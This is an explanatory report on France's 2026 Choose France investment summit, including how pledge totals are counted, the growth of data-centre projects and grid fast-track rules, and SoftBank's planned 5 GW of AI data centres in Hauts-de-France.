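# Choose France 2026 and its €93 billion of investment announcements

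## The Choose France summit and what its totals count, 2018 to 2024

The ninth Choose France summit took place at Versailles on 1 June 2026 and produced 71 investment announcements worth €93 billion. The companies behind them expect to create more than 15,600 jobs, according to Business France's *9th Summit* (2026), the official press kit.

Choose France is a yearly meeting at which the French president and ministers try to persuade the heads of foreign companies to invest in France. Emmanuel Macron launched it at the Palace of Versailles in January 2018, eight months into his presidency. Unemployment was near 10%, and the new government was cutting taxes on companies and the very rich. The news report *With Versailles business summit, Macron seeks to bank on global appeal* describes Macron as keen to show the French that those cuts would bring investment. Some 140 executives had lunch at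 the palace, heard the prime minister answer questions in English, and attended "speed dating" sessions with ministers. The summit served as a warm-up for the World Economic Forum, which opened in Davos the next day.

The event has grown since, but its format is much the same. More than 200 business leaders from some 50 countries came in 2026, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Choose France 2026* (2026). The event centres on private meetings between company heads and the president, ministers or French business leaders. Business France counts over 400 of these meetings a year. The 2026 programme added round tables on electronics and energy, one with about ten Chinese investors, and a side event for sovereign wealth funds and foreign public pension funds.

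The president and the government issue the invitations, and a General Secretariat organizes the event, including the furniture and the waste contractors. Business France, the state agency that promotes French exports and tries to attract foreign companies, does the long work with investors. Its staff look for possible projects and support a company "from first contact right through to final approval", as its investment chief, Marie-Cécile Tardieu, puts it in Business France's *Economic attractiveness* (2026). The company can then announce the project at the summit.

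Companies can announce a project at almost any point in its development. Most of the investments they presented at the first summit were already in the works, NDTV's *French President Hosts 140 CEOs In Pre-Davos Charm Offensive* reported that day. By contrast, the French Foreign Ministry's press kit for the eighth summit, *8e édition du Sommet* (2025), includes among its announcements a chip-assembly plant about which Foxconn, Thales and Radiall had only begun preliminary talks. Some companies also announce investments before the summit. In 2020 Toyota announced €100 million for its Valenciennes factory six days beforehand, the trade magazine Le Moci reported, and the money was still included in that year's commitments.

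### Pledges, investment decisions and foreign direct investment

Each summit's headline total, including the €93 billion for 2026, is the government's sum of the pledges companies made at or around that summit. A pledge, or announcement, is a company's public statement that it intends to invest, so the total counts planned investment rather than money already spent.

The press kit gives each company a paragraph, with no standard format. In 2026 the Swiss group Liebherr pledged around €90 million to almost double the capacity of an engine plant in Colmar, which is investment in the usual sense. The E-Sport Foundation pledged around €250 million to stage a video-game tournament in Paris, including hotels, broadcasting and ceremonies. Oracle announced a new Paris office without giving a figure.

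Business France also counts investment decisions separately. Its *Annual Report Foreign Investment in France 2025* lists 1,878 decisions for that year, with 47,734 jobs, but gives no total in euros. A project normally has to create or keep jobs in France to qualify. One that creates no jobs can still qualify if it safeguards, decarbonises or digitises a site and represents at least €100,000 of investment. Staff collect candidates from public announcements, the agency's foreign offices and regional partners, then check each one with those partners.

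After that, a project's size does not affect the count. A new clothing store counts as one project, as does a giant data centre, and shops made up 522 of the 1,878 decisions. Until 2025 the agency also counted only the jobs that a company expected within three years, and it grouped shop openings by *département*. It has dropped both practices and warns against comparing the affected figures with those of earlier years. The consulting firm EY (2026), whose survey is the basis for France's claim to be Europe's leading destination for foreign investment, counted 852 projects in France in 2025. EY leaves out shops, hotels and takeovers of failing sites, and Business France says that EY also misses projects that the press did not report.

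Investment decisions are firmer than some pledges, but they are still plans. According to a commentary from Aix-Marseille University, the annual report does not document the gap between projected and actual jobs, and has no data on foreign companies that closed sites or pulled out.

The Banque de France compiles the balance-of-payments figure for foreign direct investment, which covers transactions that have taken place. Its *Direct investment* defines a direct investment relationship as beginning when a foreign investor holds at least 10% of the capital or votes of a French company. From then on, all cross-border financing within the group counts: share purchases, loans, trade credit, and profits the French company retains. Real estate purchases also count.

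The result is a net figure, so it can be negative. Inflows fell by about half, from €38.4 billion in 2024 to €19.4 billion in 2025, according to Banque de France's *La balance des paiements et la position extérieure de la France* (2026). In 2025, new share capital added €21.0 billion and reinvested profits €2.1 billion, while loans within multinational groups subtracted €3.7 billion. Investors from Japan, the source of the largest pledge of 2026, withdrew a net €0.8 billion from France in 2025. The summit's headline total cannot be negative, because companies do not announce closures there.

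Comparing a summit's total with a year's foreign investment inflow is misleading, as the hypothetical example below shows. Prakash (2024), in *France bags $16 billion investment boost from Microsoft, Pfizer and others*, compared that year's €15 billion summit total with an annual inflow of $36.4 billion to give a sense of scale. By the same method, the €93 billion of 2026 would be nearly five times all foreign investment in France in 2025.

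Suppose a Canadian company pledges a €1 billion data centre, to be built over five years with €300 million of its own money and €700 million from French banks. The headline total rises by €1 billion on the day of the summit. Business France counts one investment decision and the planned jobs. The Banque de France records €300 million, in whichever years the parent company sends it, and does not count the bank loans as direct investment because no foreign owner supplied them. If the company instead buys an existing French data centre with €1 billion of its own money, the Banque de France records the full amount at once, even though the purchase adds no new building.

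So balance-of-payments data can't easily show whether pledges are carried out. The Banque de France warns that yearly changes in inflows are "not a reliable measure of a country's attractiveness", since a few large mergers can swing them. The figures by country can also mislead. Luxembourg was the largest source of inflows in 2025, with €5.2 billion, but the bank describes it as a transit country for many investments whose real owners are elsewhere.

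### "Up to", "over" and "by 2034"

The wording of announcements matters as much as the definitions, because "up to" sets a maximum but no minimum. The Mexican energy company BioEsol plans to finance up to €200 million of projects in France, including €40 million of its own direct investment. The British supplier Octopus intends to invest up to €150 million in a heat-pump factory as soon as installation volumes reach the required level. If they never reach it, Octopus can spend nothing without breaking its pledge.

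Other companies state a minimum (Databricks promised "over €258 million") or an approximate figure. Because the total adds maximums, minimums and estimates together, the true amount could end up higher or lower. This hardly matters for small pledges, but SoftBank pledged "up to €75 billion", and the 2026 total includes that pledge at €45 billion. Counting the higher figure instead would add €30 billion, which is more than the entire total of most earlier summits.

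The totals also combine pledges that cover different periods. In the 2026 edition, the Swiss drugmaker Sandoz pledged about €150 million more for its Toulouse site through 2034, an average of less than €17 million a year. The Spanish rocket company PLD Space pledged €35 million in the same edition for 2025 and 2026, so its spending period began before the summit. Because a headline total adds up planned spending with many different end dates, dividing it by any single-year figure gives a number without much meaning.

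Some pledges also build on older ones. GSK's 2026 announcement was for nearly €140 million, but it also gives the total for the company's 2026 to 2028 plan, almost €550 million. Which figure to use depends on whether the count covers only additional investment. Even a count of new announcements can include earlier commitments. In 2025, €20.8 billion of the total came from firming up commitments made at an AI summit three months earlier.

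### The totals from 2018 to 2024

Business France reprints the results of past summits in each press kit. These are the official figures for the first seven years.

| Year | Announcements | Headline total |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2018 | 11 | €2.1 billion |
| 2019 | 10 | €607 million |
| 2020 | 16 | €1.8 billion |
| 2021 | 22 | €3.6 billion |
| 2022 | 35 | €10.8 billion |
| 2023 | 28 | €13 billion |
| 2024 | 56 | €15 billion |

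Together they total 178 announcements and €46.9 billion. The last two rows match the government's figures at the time. The French Foreign Ministry's *6e édition du Sommet* (2023) lists the same 28 announcements and €13 billion, and Prakash reported the same 56 projects and €15 billion in 2024.

The table's earlier rows match other sources less well. *Choose France Summit*, a page from Campus France, the agency that promotes French universities abroad, reports pledges of "up to 3.5 billion Euros" over five years from the first summit, while the table gives €2.1 billion. The gap for 2020 is much wider. Le Moci reported that the government had announced more than €8 billion that January, over four times the table's later figure of €1.8 billion.

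Part of the 2020 gap probably comes from ships. The cruise line MSC signed contracts worth more than €2 billion for two vessels from the Saint-Nazaire shipyard, which exceeds the whole official total for the year. The order was a purchase from a French supplier, not a foreign company's investment in building or expanding a site. MSC is also missing from the map of 2018–2024 announcements in the 2025 press kit, which includes Coca-Cola, AstraZeneca, Toyota, FedEx and Adecco. Those five companies' pledges, as Le Moci listed them, add up to about €1.7 billion, close to the official figure. If the government did exclude the ships, the later figure is more sensible, but it is still generous because Coca-Cola's "up to" €1 billion over five years included €500 million to support its brands, including through advertising and sponsorship.

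The 2022 row, by contrast, overstates the summit's total. Campus France reported commitments worth €6.7 billion from 14 companies at that July's summit. The table lists 35 announcements worth €10.8 billion, so it seems to include some made outside that one day at Versailles.

On the official figures, the total rose about sevenfold between 2018 and 2024. Measured from the €3.5 billion quoted for the first summit, it rose a little over fourfold, with a 2020 peak that no longer appears in the table. The growth depended on a few very large pledges, which is why the 2023 total was almost as high as the 2024 total with half as many announcements. Microsoft alone pledged €4 billion of the €15 billion in 2024, for cloud computing and AI.

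### Megawatts and gigawatts

Pledges for data centres, which are buildings full of computers, usually include a figure in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) as well as a sum of money. This figure is the electrical power the data centre can draw, the usual measure of its size. One megawatt is 1,000 kilowatts, and one gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. An electric kettle draws about 2 kilowatts, so 1 MW would run about 500 kettles at once and 1 GW would run about half a million.

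A data centre that drew 1 GW day and night would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) in a year, roughly a tenth of the 90 terawatt-hours of electricity that France exported in 2024. The data centre projects in the 2026 press kit range from an 18 MW campus near Lyon to SoftBank's 5 GW across the country.

Like the sums in euros, these figures are mostly targets. For example, Verne and Ardian plan a campus in the Paris region with a target capacity of 500 MW, but expect to reach only about half of that by 2030.

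## How data centres became the summit's main business, February 2025 to May 2026

AI and data centres already accounted for €7 billion of the €15 billion that companies pledged at Choose France in 2024. In February 2025, at the international AI Action Summit in Paris, Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI over the coming years.

Two backers accounted for up to 64% of the €109 billion. Reuters listed €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, and up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the Emirati share at €30 billion to €50 billion, starting with money from the investment firm MGX, and reported that most of the €109 billion would go into data centres.

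Macron told the summit that companies had "confirmed" the €109 billion, according to the transcript on the government information site Vie publique. Three months later, the Foreign Ministry's press kit for Choose France 2025 called the same money "investment intentions". "Intentions" is more accurate, because the total includes a figure of "up to" €50 billion. The total may also overlap slightly with earlier pledges. Reuters' list includes €1.2 billion that Amazon had pledged at Choose France in 2024, whereas the ministry presents the €109 billion as additional to that summit's pledges.

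### Why the 2025 summit has two totals

The eighth Choose France summit, on 19 May 2025, produced 53 announcements and a headline total of €40.8 billion, which Business France repeats in its 2026 press kit. Some news reports gave about half as much. The Pakistani business newspaper Profit, in *Choose France summit secures €20 billion in new investments* (2025), treated another €20 billion for AI as separate because it dated from the February summit.

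Both totals are correct. Three of the 53 announcements, worth €20.8 billion, confirmed pledges from February: €10 billion from Brookfield, €8.5 billion from MGX and its partners, and €2.3 billion from the American data-centre operator Digital Realty. The other announcements, worth €20 billion, were new pledges. Adding February's €109 billion to May's €40.8 billion therefore counts €20.8 billion twice, and the two events together produced about €129 billion.

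The three confirmed projects were at different stages. Digital Realty had started work on a €300 million data centre in Marseille and had a building permit for a €2 billion campus at Dugny, near Paris. Brookfield had chosen a site at Cambrai, in the north, where it planned to start work in 2026. It expected at least 300 MW there in the short term and hoped to reach 1 GW. MGX was planning a 1.4 GW campus in the Paris region by 2030 with the state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia. Its €8.5 billion was for a first stage that the partners hoped to open in 2028.

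The €20 billion of new pledges also included some data centres. Prologis, an American warehouse company, pledged more than €6.4 billion, of which nearly €1 billion was for warehouses. The remaining €5.4 billion or so was presumably for the four data-centre projects it announced in the Paris region, which total 584 MW and are due to be fully operational by 2035.

On that reading, data centres made up about €26 billion of the €40.8 billion, or 64%. They made up only about 27% of the new pledges. Whether data centres were already the summit's main business in 2025 therefore depends on which total one uses.

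### Electricity, sites and a task force

France's main attraction for these companies was its electricity. About 95% of French generation is low-carbon, and the Foreign Ministry's 2025 press kit gives its emissions as 21.3 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2024, compared with an EU average of 292 grams in 2023. EDF, the main supplier, was aiming for an average price of around €70 per megawatt-hour, before taxes and network charges, for power from existing nuclear plants over the next 15 years. At that price, electricity for a 1 GW data centre running at full power all year would cost about €610 million.

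The government offered large, steady users of the high-voltage grid a discount of €5.70 per megawatt-hour on their network charges, which would save a 1 GW data centre about €50 million a year. Data centres also pay a reduced electricity tax of €10 per megawatt-hour. The industry wants €3, the rate for other electricity-intensive businesses, according to *Plug Baby Plug* (2026), by the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages, a working group of companies and officials set up by the government. That would save a 1 GW site another €61 million a year.

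France's electricity surplus gave the government its own reason to want these customers. In December 2025 RTE, the operator of the high-voltage grid, said the country had entered a phase of "overcapacity". Data centres use a lot of electricity at a steady rate and take less time to build than most other large consumers. But developers still need suitable land and a grid connection.

To help data centre developers find land, the government drew up a list of sites with enough space, access to the grid and local support. The list had 35 sites in February 2025 and 65 by May. Ten of the 65 suited projects above 250 MW, in most cases up to 1 GW. Another 22 suited projects of 50 to 250 MW, and 33 suited smaller ones. Thirty of the 65 were on brownfield or already built-up land. The 2026 press kit gives a total of 63. The list is confidential, so outsiders can't check why the total fell or how many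 sites are still free. Interested companies send their requirements to Business France.

Business France also belongs to the state task force for data centres, along with RTE and the government's enterprise directorate, the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE). The DGE leads the task force, which the government created in early 2025 to help developers find sites and connect them to the grid quickly. By June 2026 it was supporting 56 companies.

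### The fast-track connection

Connecting to the grid is the slow part of a data centre project. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Securing Network Access*, advises developers to plan for seven to ten years under the standard procedure. By November 2025, more than 170 industrial projects had contracted connection requests with RTE, totalling over 30 GW, three times what French industry currently uses.

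Much of this queue consists of projects that exist only as plans. The Groupe de travail numérique describes a "race" to reserve capacity, in which early applicants can hold it for projects that are far from ready. The grid itself still has spare capacity in most of the areas concerned. RTE is working on a reform, planned to start in early 2027, that would favour projects that are ready to build.

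The fast-track connection lets a few very large projects avoid this wait. It is for users of 400 MW to 1 GW, who connect directly to the 400 kV grid in three to four years. The French energy regulator, CRE, approved the procedure in its *Délibération de la Commission de régulation de l'énergie du 7 mai 2025* (2025). It works as follows:

1. **The state picks a site.** The site must have several dozen hectares of land close to the 400 kV grid. RTE checks that it can supply a large amount of power there quickly and without restrictions, even if it has to take expensive measures until it has reinforced the network.
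2. **RTE reserves the capacity.** It does this at the state's request, for nine months, with a possible extension of three. Projects that have already accepted a connection offer in the area keep their place.
3. **The site's owner or developer chooses a project.** It may hold a competition, but doesn't have to. Candidates provide a bank guarantee worth 10% of the cost of the connection works.
4. **The chosen company signs a connection commitment.** The document sets out the technical solution, cost and expected date. The company pays 30% of the total connection cost at this point, and any reserved capacity it doesn't need goes back to other users.
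5. **The company obtains a building permit.** It has up to 16 months from signing the commitment. It then signs the full connection agreement and pays another 60%. If it misses the deadline, RTE can end the project after a formal warning and release the capacity, unless the state wants to keep it for someone else.
6. **RTE builds the connection.** The company pays the balance when the connection is ready.

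A developer has paid about 90% of the expected connection cost before RTE delivers any power, which should put off speculators. The price also includes a special charge for getting full power before RTE has finished reinforcing the grid. CRE asked RTE to allow for exceptions to the 16-month limit when a permit is late despite the company's best efforts.

Some companies wanted the same treatment for smaller connections. CRE refused because the exception would have covered almost every project. The industry has not given up. A year later, the working group recommended opening the fast track to sites on the 225 kV grid.

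RTE began with these five sites, at the government's request.

| Site | Region | Initial capacity |
|---|---|---:|
| Le Bosquel | Hauts-de-France | 1,000 MW |
| Escaudain | Hauts-de-France | 700 MW |
| Port of Dunkirk | Hauts-de-France | 700 MW |
| Fouju | Île-de-France | 700 MW |
| Montereau | Île-de-France | 700 MW |

Together they total 3.8 GW. Dunkirk joined the other four after the 2025 summit. RTE (2026) wrote a preliminary connection note for a port site at Bourbourg and described the note as a non-binding working document.

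All five sites had takers by May 2026, according to the working group. The MGX consortium signed the first fast-track agreement, for Fouju, on 26 January 2026. Brookfield's data-centre company, Data4, has the Escaudain site, and SoftBank's plan includes data centres at Le Bosquel and Dunkirk.

### Projects of major national interest

Building permits can also take years, so the government opened the status of project of major national interest (PINM) to data centres. Parliament had created this status for industrial projects in 2023. The extension was part of a long bill on simplifying business rules, which Parliament passed in April 2026. On 21 May, the Constitutional Council struck down 25 of the bill's articles. Guimbretiere (2026) welcomed the decision for the CFDT trade union in *Une censure du Conseil constitutionnel qui rappelle l'exigence de dialogue démocratique*. The Council left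 the data-centre extension in place, and the law took its final form on 26 May, six days before the Versailles summit.

The government can now grant the status of project of major national interest (PINM) by decree to a data centre of particular importance for the digital transition, the ecological transition or national sovereignty. It can consider the investment, the installed power or the benefits for French industry. The version of the bill on the Sénat's website sets no minimum for any of these and no limit on the number of projects.

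The status allows the state to amend local planning documents that block a developer's project, although local government normally makes such changes. The state can also issue the building permit, with the local authority's agreement, and have the grid connection prioritised or accelerated. The law allows exemptions from local height limits too, but these need a further decree.

The authorities can still refuse a permit where water is structurally short. The 2026 press kit lists help with protected-species exemptions among the benefits of PINM status, but data centres get less help than this implies. A developer needs an exemption to disturb a protected species, and one of the conditions is an overriding public interest in the project. Industrial projects can have that interest recognised through PINM status, but data centres cannot, as the ecology ministry explains in *Loi n°2026-403 du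 26 mai 2026 de simplification de la vie économique* (2026). A data centre might still obtain the recognition by another route, since the same law makes it available to any project that the state formally declares to be in the general interest.

The bill that Parliament passed in April also allowed the energy minister to ask RTE to reserve grid capacity for large industrial and digital projects. It allowed RTE to charge those projects extra for early access to full power. These are the central features of the fast track, which until then had been based on a procedure approved by the regulator.

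Critics objected to PINM status for data centres. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, in *Projet de loi de simplification de la vie économique* (2025), proposed deleting the data-centre article because it was poorly targeted and set no limit on development. The final criteria are still loose enough for the objection to apply. *Souveraineté numérique* (2026), from EGE, a French school of economic warfare, includes the complaint that the status deprives local politicians of influence. It also questions the sovereignty argument, since a data centre in France may have foreign operators, owners and technology.

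The industry wanted the law to go further. The working group asked that data centres with PINM status be allowed to seek exemptions from environmental studies, as RTE already can for some important grid works. It argued that a company could otherwise have its connection approved quickly and still be waiting for permission to build.

### Eleven companies with a site, and 6 GW or 15 GW

Thirteen companies had announced data-centre investments at the AI Action Summit and Choose France 2025. By the 2026 summit, 11 of them had "secured at least one site", according to the press kit. The largest investors could meet this measure easily. Brookfield's 2025 plans involved three sites, but securing one would have been enough for it to count. A company can also secure a site without having a building permit, a grid connection or financing.

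Elsewhere in the same press kit, the share is "more than 75%" of 13 developers, which is compatible with 11 out of 13, or 85%. However, the second count also includes Choose France – Édition France, a meeting for companies investing in their home country that the Direction générale des Entreprises (2025) announced for 17 November 2025. Either that event added no new developers, or Business France reused an older sentence.

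The figures for electrical capacity are harder to reconcile. Business France puts the capacity developers have secured for data centres at 6 GW "to date" in one chapter and at 15 GW "since the end of 2025" four pages later, without defining either figure.

The 6 GW and 15 GW figures most likely cover different groups. The 6 GW comes directly after a sentence about the 13 companies, while the 15 GW follows one about the 56 companies that the task force supports. "Secured" may also mean a firm connection agreement in one place and a reservation in the queue in the other. Other figures fit either explanation. RTE was already connecting 5 GW of data centres in May 2025, so 6 GW would be a modest increase a year later, and 15 GW would be about half of the 30 GW that industrial projects had requested by November. The safer single figure is 6 GW, but it doesn't measure data centres in operation.

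Even 6 GW is nearly nine times the 683 MW installed at the end of 2024 in the Paris region, Europe's third-largest data-centre market. A 2025 industry forecast cited by the working group put the national total for commercial data centres at 4 to 4.3 GW in 2035. Either that forecast is already out of date, or companies will leave much of their secured capacity unused.

The difference also affects whether France's electricity surplus could cover the data centres' demand. Running constantly at full power, 6 GW of data centres would use about 53 TWh a year, well below the 90 TWh that France exported in 2024. At 15 GW they would use about 131 TWh, and France would need to generate more power or cut consumption elsewhere.

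## SoftBank's plan, announced on 30 May 2026

On 30 May 2026, two days before the Versailles summit, the Japanese company SoftBank Group (2026) announced that it would develop and operate 5 GW of AI data centres in France, for up to €75 billion. Olivier Blum, chief executive of the French electrical-equipment maker Schneider Electric, told Agence France-Presse that France had roughly 1.5 GW of data centres of all kinds at the end of 2025 (Free Malaysia Today, *SoftBank to spend €75bil on AI centres in France*, 2026). SoftBank was proposing to build more than three times that capacity.

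SoftBank is an investment holding company in Tokyo, founded in 1981 by Masayoshi Son, who still runs it. It owns most of the chip designer Arm, and its Vision Funds buy stakes in technology companies. Hummel (2026) reported for Reuters, in *SoftBank to build up AI data centres in France with major investment*, that by the end of May SoftBank had invested more than $30 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for a stake of about 11%.

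Before this plan, SoftBank's large data-centre projects had been in the United States. SoftBank is a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion American building programme, with OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, the Emirati investor behind the Fouju campus near Paris. In March 2026 SoftBank announced a 10 GW complex in Ohio that could cost another $500 billion, according to *SoftBank plans up to €75 billion investment in French AI centers* (Berthelot, 2026). The French economy minister, Roland Lescure, called the new plan the group's first of this kind in Europe.

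### From 2 GW to 5 GW in two months

The plan began with a conversation between Emmanuel Macron and Masayoshi Son on 1 April, during Macron's state visit to Japan. Both men described it at the Élysée Palace on 1 June, and a machine-made transcript of their remarks is online as *President Macron and SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son Deliver Joint Statement in Paris* (2026). Macron asked Son to build AI data centres in France, and then asked whether he was quick, because Choose France was only two months away. Son offered to try for 2 GW if the French government helped SoftBank find sites. They then exchanged text messages, and Son raised the target to 5 GW.

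According to Bloomberg's account in Berthelot's article, Son suggested investing as much as $100 billion in France. He was used to requests for investment from company leaders, but an approach from a head of state intrigued him. The plan he announced was worth up to about $87 billion at that day's exchange rate.

Two months is very little time to find sites for several gigawatts of capacity, but it helped that public bodies in Hauts-de-France, the northernmost region of mainland France, were already looking for developers. The local authority at Le Bosquel had just lost its developer, and the state-owned electricity company EDF invited bids for a former power station at Bouchain. *SoftBank chooses the Hauts-de-France region for its AI infrastructure* (2026), published by the regional investment agency Nord France Invest, lists the region, Business France, the port of Dunkirk and three local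 authorities among those that worked on the project.

Son's main stated reason for choosing France was electricity. He told the newspaper La Tribune Dimanche that France's position as a producer and exporter of energy was "absolutely decisive", in Hummel's translation. He also said Macron's personal commitment to the French economy had impressed him. SoftBank also cited France's grid, available industrial land and supply of engineers in its release.

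At the Élysée, Son described electricity as a raw material that France could turn into "intelligence" and export at a higher value, while still exporting power. France could do both, but 5 GW of data centres running constantly at full power would use about 44 TWh a year, roughly half of what France exported in 2024.

### The full plan and the first phase

SoftBank's plan has a detailed part and a vague part.

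| | Capacity | Investment | Location | Date |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| First phase | 3.1 GW | €45 billion | Three sites in Hauts-de-France | By 2031 |
| Remainder | 1.9 GW | Up to €30 billion | "Additional sites across France" | None given |
| Full plan | 5 GW | Up to €75 billion | | None given |

The middle row is a subtraction. SoftBank published only the other two sets of figures.

In its main release, SoftBank described only the first phase as part of Choose France 2026, which matches the €45 billion in the official total. But in a separate release about Le Bosquel on the same day, SoftBank Group (2026) described the whole 5 GW commitment as "announced as part of the 2026 Choose France summit". The paragraph on SoftBank in Business France's *9th Summit Press Kit* (2026) also opens with 5 GW and "up to €75 billion" before mentioning the first phase.

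News reports differed in the same way. Hummel's article for Reuters opened with €45 billion, while the Agence France-Presse report opened with €75 billion and left out "up to". Son had also left it out when he told La Tribune Dimanche that the investment would be "€75 billion in total".

SoftBank has not announced locations or dates for the remaining 1.9 GW. On 1 June Son said that the company was evaluating sites for another 3 GW, which is more than it needs and would let it drop some of them. Macron first said that the additional sites had been identified, but a little later spoke less definitely of "all the potential sites". At €30 billion, the 1.9 GW would cost slightly more per gigawatt than the first phase, but that figure is a maximum, so the difference may mean nothing.

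*SoftBank in France*, an article from the French trade site ActuIA, treats the €45 billion as a firm commitment and the other €30 billion as conditional on the first phase succeeding. Both claims go further than SoftBank's release. SoftBank wrote that the first phase "includes plans to deliver" 3.1 GW, which is weaker than a firm commitment. The release does not make the other €30 billion conditional on the first phase succeeding, although "up to" would let the company stop at 3.1 GW for any reason.

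The dates are also approximate. Hummel, citing La Tribune Dimanche, gives 2028 for the opening of Le Bosquel and 2031 for Dunkirk. In the same sentence, Hummel puts the two sites' combined capacity at more than 5 GW, which must be a mistake, since SoftBank plans 3.1 GW at three sites. The summary published with the Élysée transcript lists earlier targets of the end of 2029 and mid-2030 for finalising sites and the end of 2030 for full production, but doesn't make clear which sites these cover. The only date in SoftBank's main release is "by 2031".

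### Three sites, all "secured"

Macron said at the Élysée that SoftBank had "already secured" three sites with the equivalent of 3 GW. The word "secured" covers very different situations here, as it does when Business France applies it to 6 GW and 15 GW.

| Site | Capacity | Partner | Standing at the end of May 2026 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Le Bosquel | 1 GW | Sesterce | Joint venture selected after a local call for interest |
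| Bouchain | 400 MW | EDF | Preferred bidder, with no lease signed |
| Loon-Plage, near Dunkirk | About 1.7 GW | None named for the data centre | No lease, permit or grid agreement announced |

SoftBank did not publish a capacity for Loon-Plage. The 1.7 GW figure is the first phase's 3.1 GW minus the capacity of the other two sites. If that figure is right, Loon-Plage accounts for more than half of the first phase, though SoftBank disclosed less about it than about either of the other sites.

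### Le Bosquel, where another company had planned a gigawatt

Le Bosquel is a village near Amiens whose business park is one of the five fast-track sites. The Communauté de communes Somme Sud-Ouest (CC2SO), a grouping of local councils, ran the call for interest that led to SoftBank's selection.

The developer is a joint venture between SoftBank, which owns the majority, and Sesterce. Sesterce was founded in 2018. It builds and operates clusters of graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing) for businesses, AI developers and large cloud companies. SoftBank's release about the site does not give Sesterce's share or how much money it will contribute.

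Fluidstack, a cloud company founded in London, had previously committed to a 1 GW AI campus at Le Bosquel but withdrew in March 2026, according to Baxtel's *Fluidstack*, an entry in an online directory of data centres. The company cancelled its European expansion to concentrate on the United States, and CC2SO reopened the search for an operator.

Fluidstack's French plans dated from the AI Action Summit of February 2025, where it signed a memorandum of understanding with two French ministers, according to World Nuclear News' *France tempts AI firms with its nuclear electricity*. The company promised 1 GW of computing capacity, with a first phase costing €10 billion. It intended to switch on the first part in 2026, with close to 500,000 AI chips, according to a report republished by BeBeez. Instead, a new developer was being sought for the site that year.

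The company and the money are new, but about a third of SoftBank's first phase replaces capacity that another company had promised in France a year earlier. Adding up the gigawatts from successive summits without removing cancelled projects would count Le Bosquel twice. Fluidstack's withdrawal also shows that a memorandum does little to bind a company whose priorities change.

SoftBank and Sesterce benefited from the work already done on the site. According to Baxtel's *Bosquel Business Park (Hauts-de-France)*, CC2SO was offering 33 hectares of land immediately, 240 MW of power within about two years, and room to grow to 1.4 GW. The 240 MW would be available in time for a 2028 opening, but the full gigawatt probably would not, since a fast-track connection takes three to four years.

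Selection is an early step in the fast-track procedure, and the 30 May release mentions no connection commitment with RTE and no building permit.

The joint venture plans to create a €10 million endowment fund and manage it with the region. The fund would promote the use of AI in local businesses, schools, universities and community groups. The campus design includes a community centre where residents can meet and discuss the project. SoftBank says the campus will limit its water use but gives no figure.

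### Bouchain, where EDF had chosen a preferred bidder

Bouchain lies between Cambrai and Valenciennes. Some early reports said only that the site was near Cambrai, which makes it easy to confuse with Brookfield's separate project there. Data Center Map's *SoftBank Bouchain* lists a working 585 MW gas power station on the site and a former 250 MW coal plant.

EDF has been looking for new uses for land like this. In February 2025 it identified four of its own sites to offer to data-centre developers, World Nuclear News reported. These sites can have good access to the high-voltage grid because power stations needed it to send out their electricity.

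After a call for expressions of interest, EDF selected SoftBank as "Preferred Bidder No. 1" to design, build and operate a 400 MW data centre at Bouchain. The title suggests EDF ranked the bidders and could turn to another if the talks failed. EDF said it judged the proposals on technical, legal and financial soundness and on how well they suited the site.

The project still had several stages to go through:

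1. SoftBank carries out technical, environmental and administrative studies.
2. During that period, SoftBank and EDF sign a preliminary construction lease.
3. SoftBank obtains the necessary authorisations.
4. The two companies sign the final lease.

EDF's announcement describes a construction lease, under which the tenant builds on land owned by someone else. It does not mention a sale, although Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that the old power station would be "transferred" to SoftBank. At the end of May, even the preliminary version of the lease was unsigned, so SoftBank had an exclusive or near-exclusive chance to develop Bouchain but no right yet to build there.

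At 400 MW, the project is just large enough for a fast-track connection, but Bouchain was not among the five sites where the procedure was in use.

### Loon-Plage is not the port's fast-track site

The press kit places one of SoftBank's data centres in "Dunkirk (Loon-Plage)" and, some twenty pages later, lists the Port of Dunkirk among the five fast-track sites. The Dunkirk project is the easiest to misread because a reader would naturally assume that these are the same place.

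They are two different sites. The fast-track land is a 21-hectare plot in the port's heavy-industry zone, in the communes of Saint-Georges-sur-l'Aa, Bourbourg and Craywick. The plot appears in Grand Port Maritime de Dunkerque's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt* (2026), the port authority's call for bids from data-centre developers. The state gave the zone fast-track status on 15 December 2025, and bids were due by noon on 15 May 2026.

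Two weeks after that deadline, the port's chief executive, Maurice Georges, and the mayor of Dunkirk, Patrice Vergriete, welcomed SoftBank's project in a joint statement. They said it came "alongside an ongoing competitive tender process" for a data centre at the western harbour. The port had not yet awarded that tender, so SoftBank's site must have been a different one. The working group's view that all five fast-track sites had takers by May was premature for Dunkirk, unless it was counting bidders as takers.

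The capacities don't match either. The port offered 700 MW, less than half of the 1.7 GW SoftBank needs at Loon-Plage. A single connection of that size would also exceed the fast track's 1 GW limit.

According to RTE's technical note for the port's plot, a pair of underground 400 kV lines can supply about 700 MW securely. To supply more, RTE would have to lay additional lines along another route, because cables placed too close together heat one another. The additional route could cause delays. With the same design, supplying 1.7 GW at Loon-Plage would take three pairs of lines.

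The port's plot would be connected to Flandres Maritimes, a substation that RTE expected to open at the end of 2028 after complex work on the lines from the Gravelines nuclear power station. SoftBank has not said which substation would serve Loon-Plage. ActuIA noted that neither RTE nor EDF had publicly confirmed a connection schedule for any of the three sites. Two new reactors should add 3,200 MW at Gravelines in 2038 or 2039, long after SoftBank's data centres are supposed to open.

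It is also unclear how SoftBank obtained the land at Loon-Plage, or whether it had done so by May. The port published a long document with conditions and a deadline for its other plot. Georges and Vergriete described the SoftBank project only as the result of "close collaboration" between the port, Business France and local organisations. They did not mention an earlier developer for the site, and EDF did not mention one for Bouchain.

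### Two factories at the port

SoftBank also plans to make some of its equipment in Dunkirk, where it intends to build an industrial cluster at the port with Schneider Electric. The cluster would have two factories. SoftBank would run one and make the enclosures that hold the equipment. Schneider would run the other and assemble power modules, which are prefabricated units containing a data centre's electrical equipment. Installing finished modules should take less time than building each electrical room on site from separate parts.

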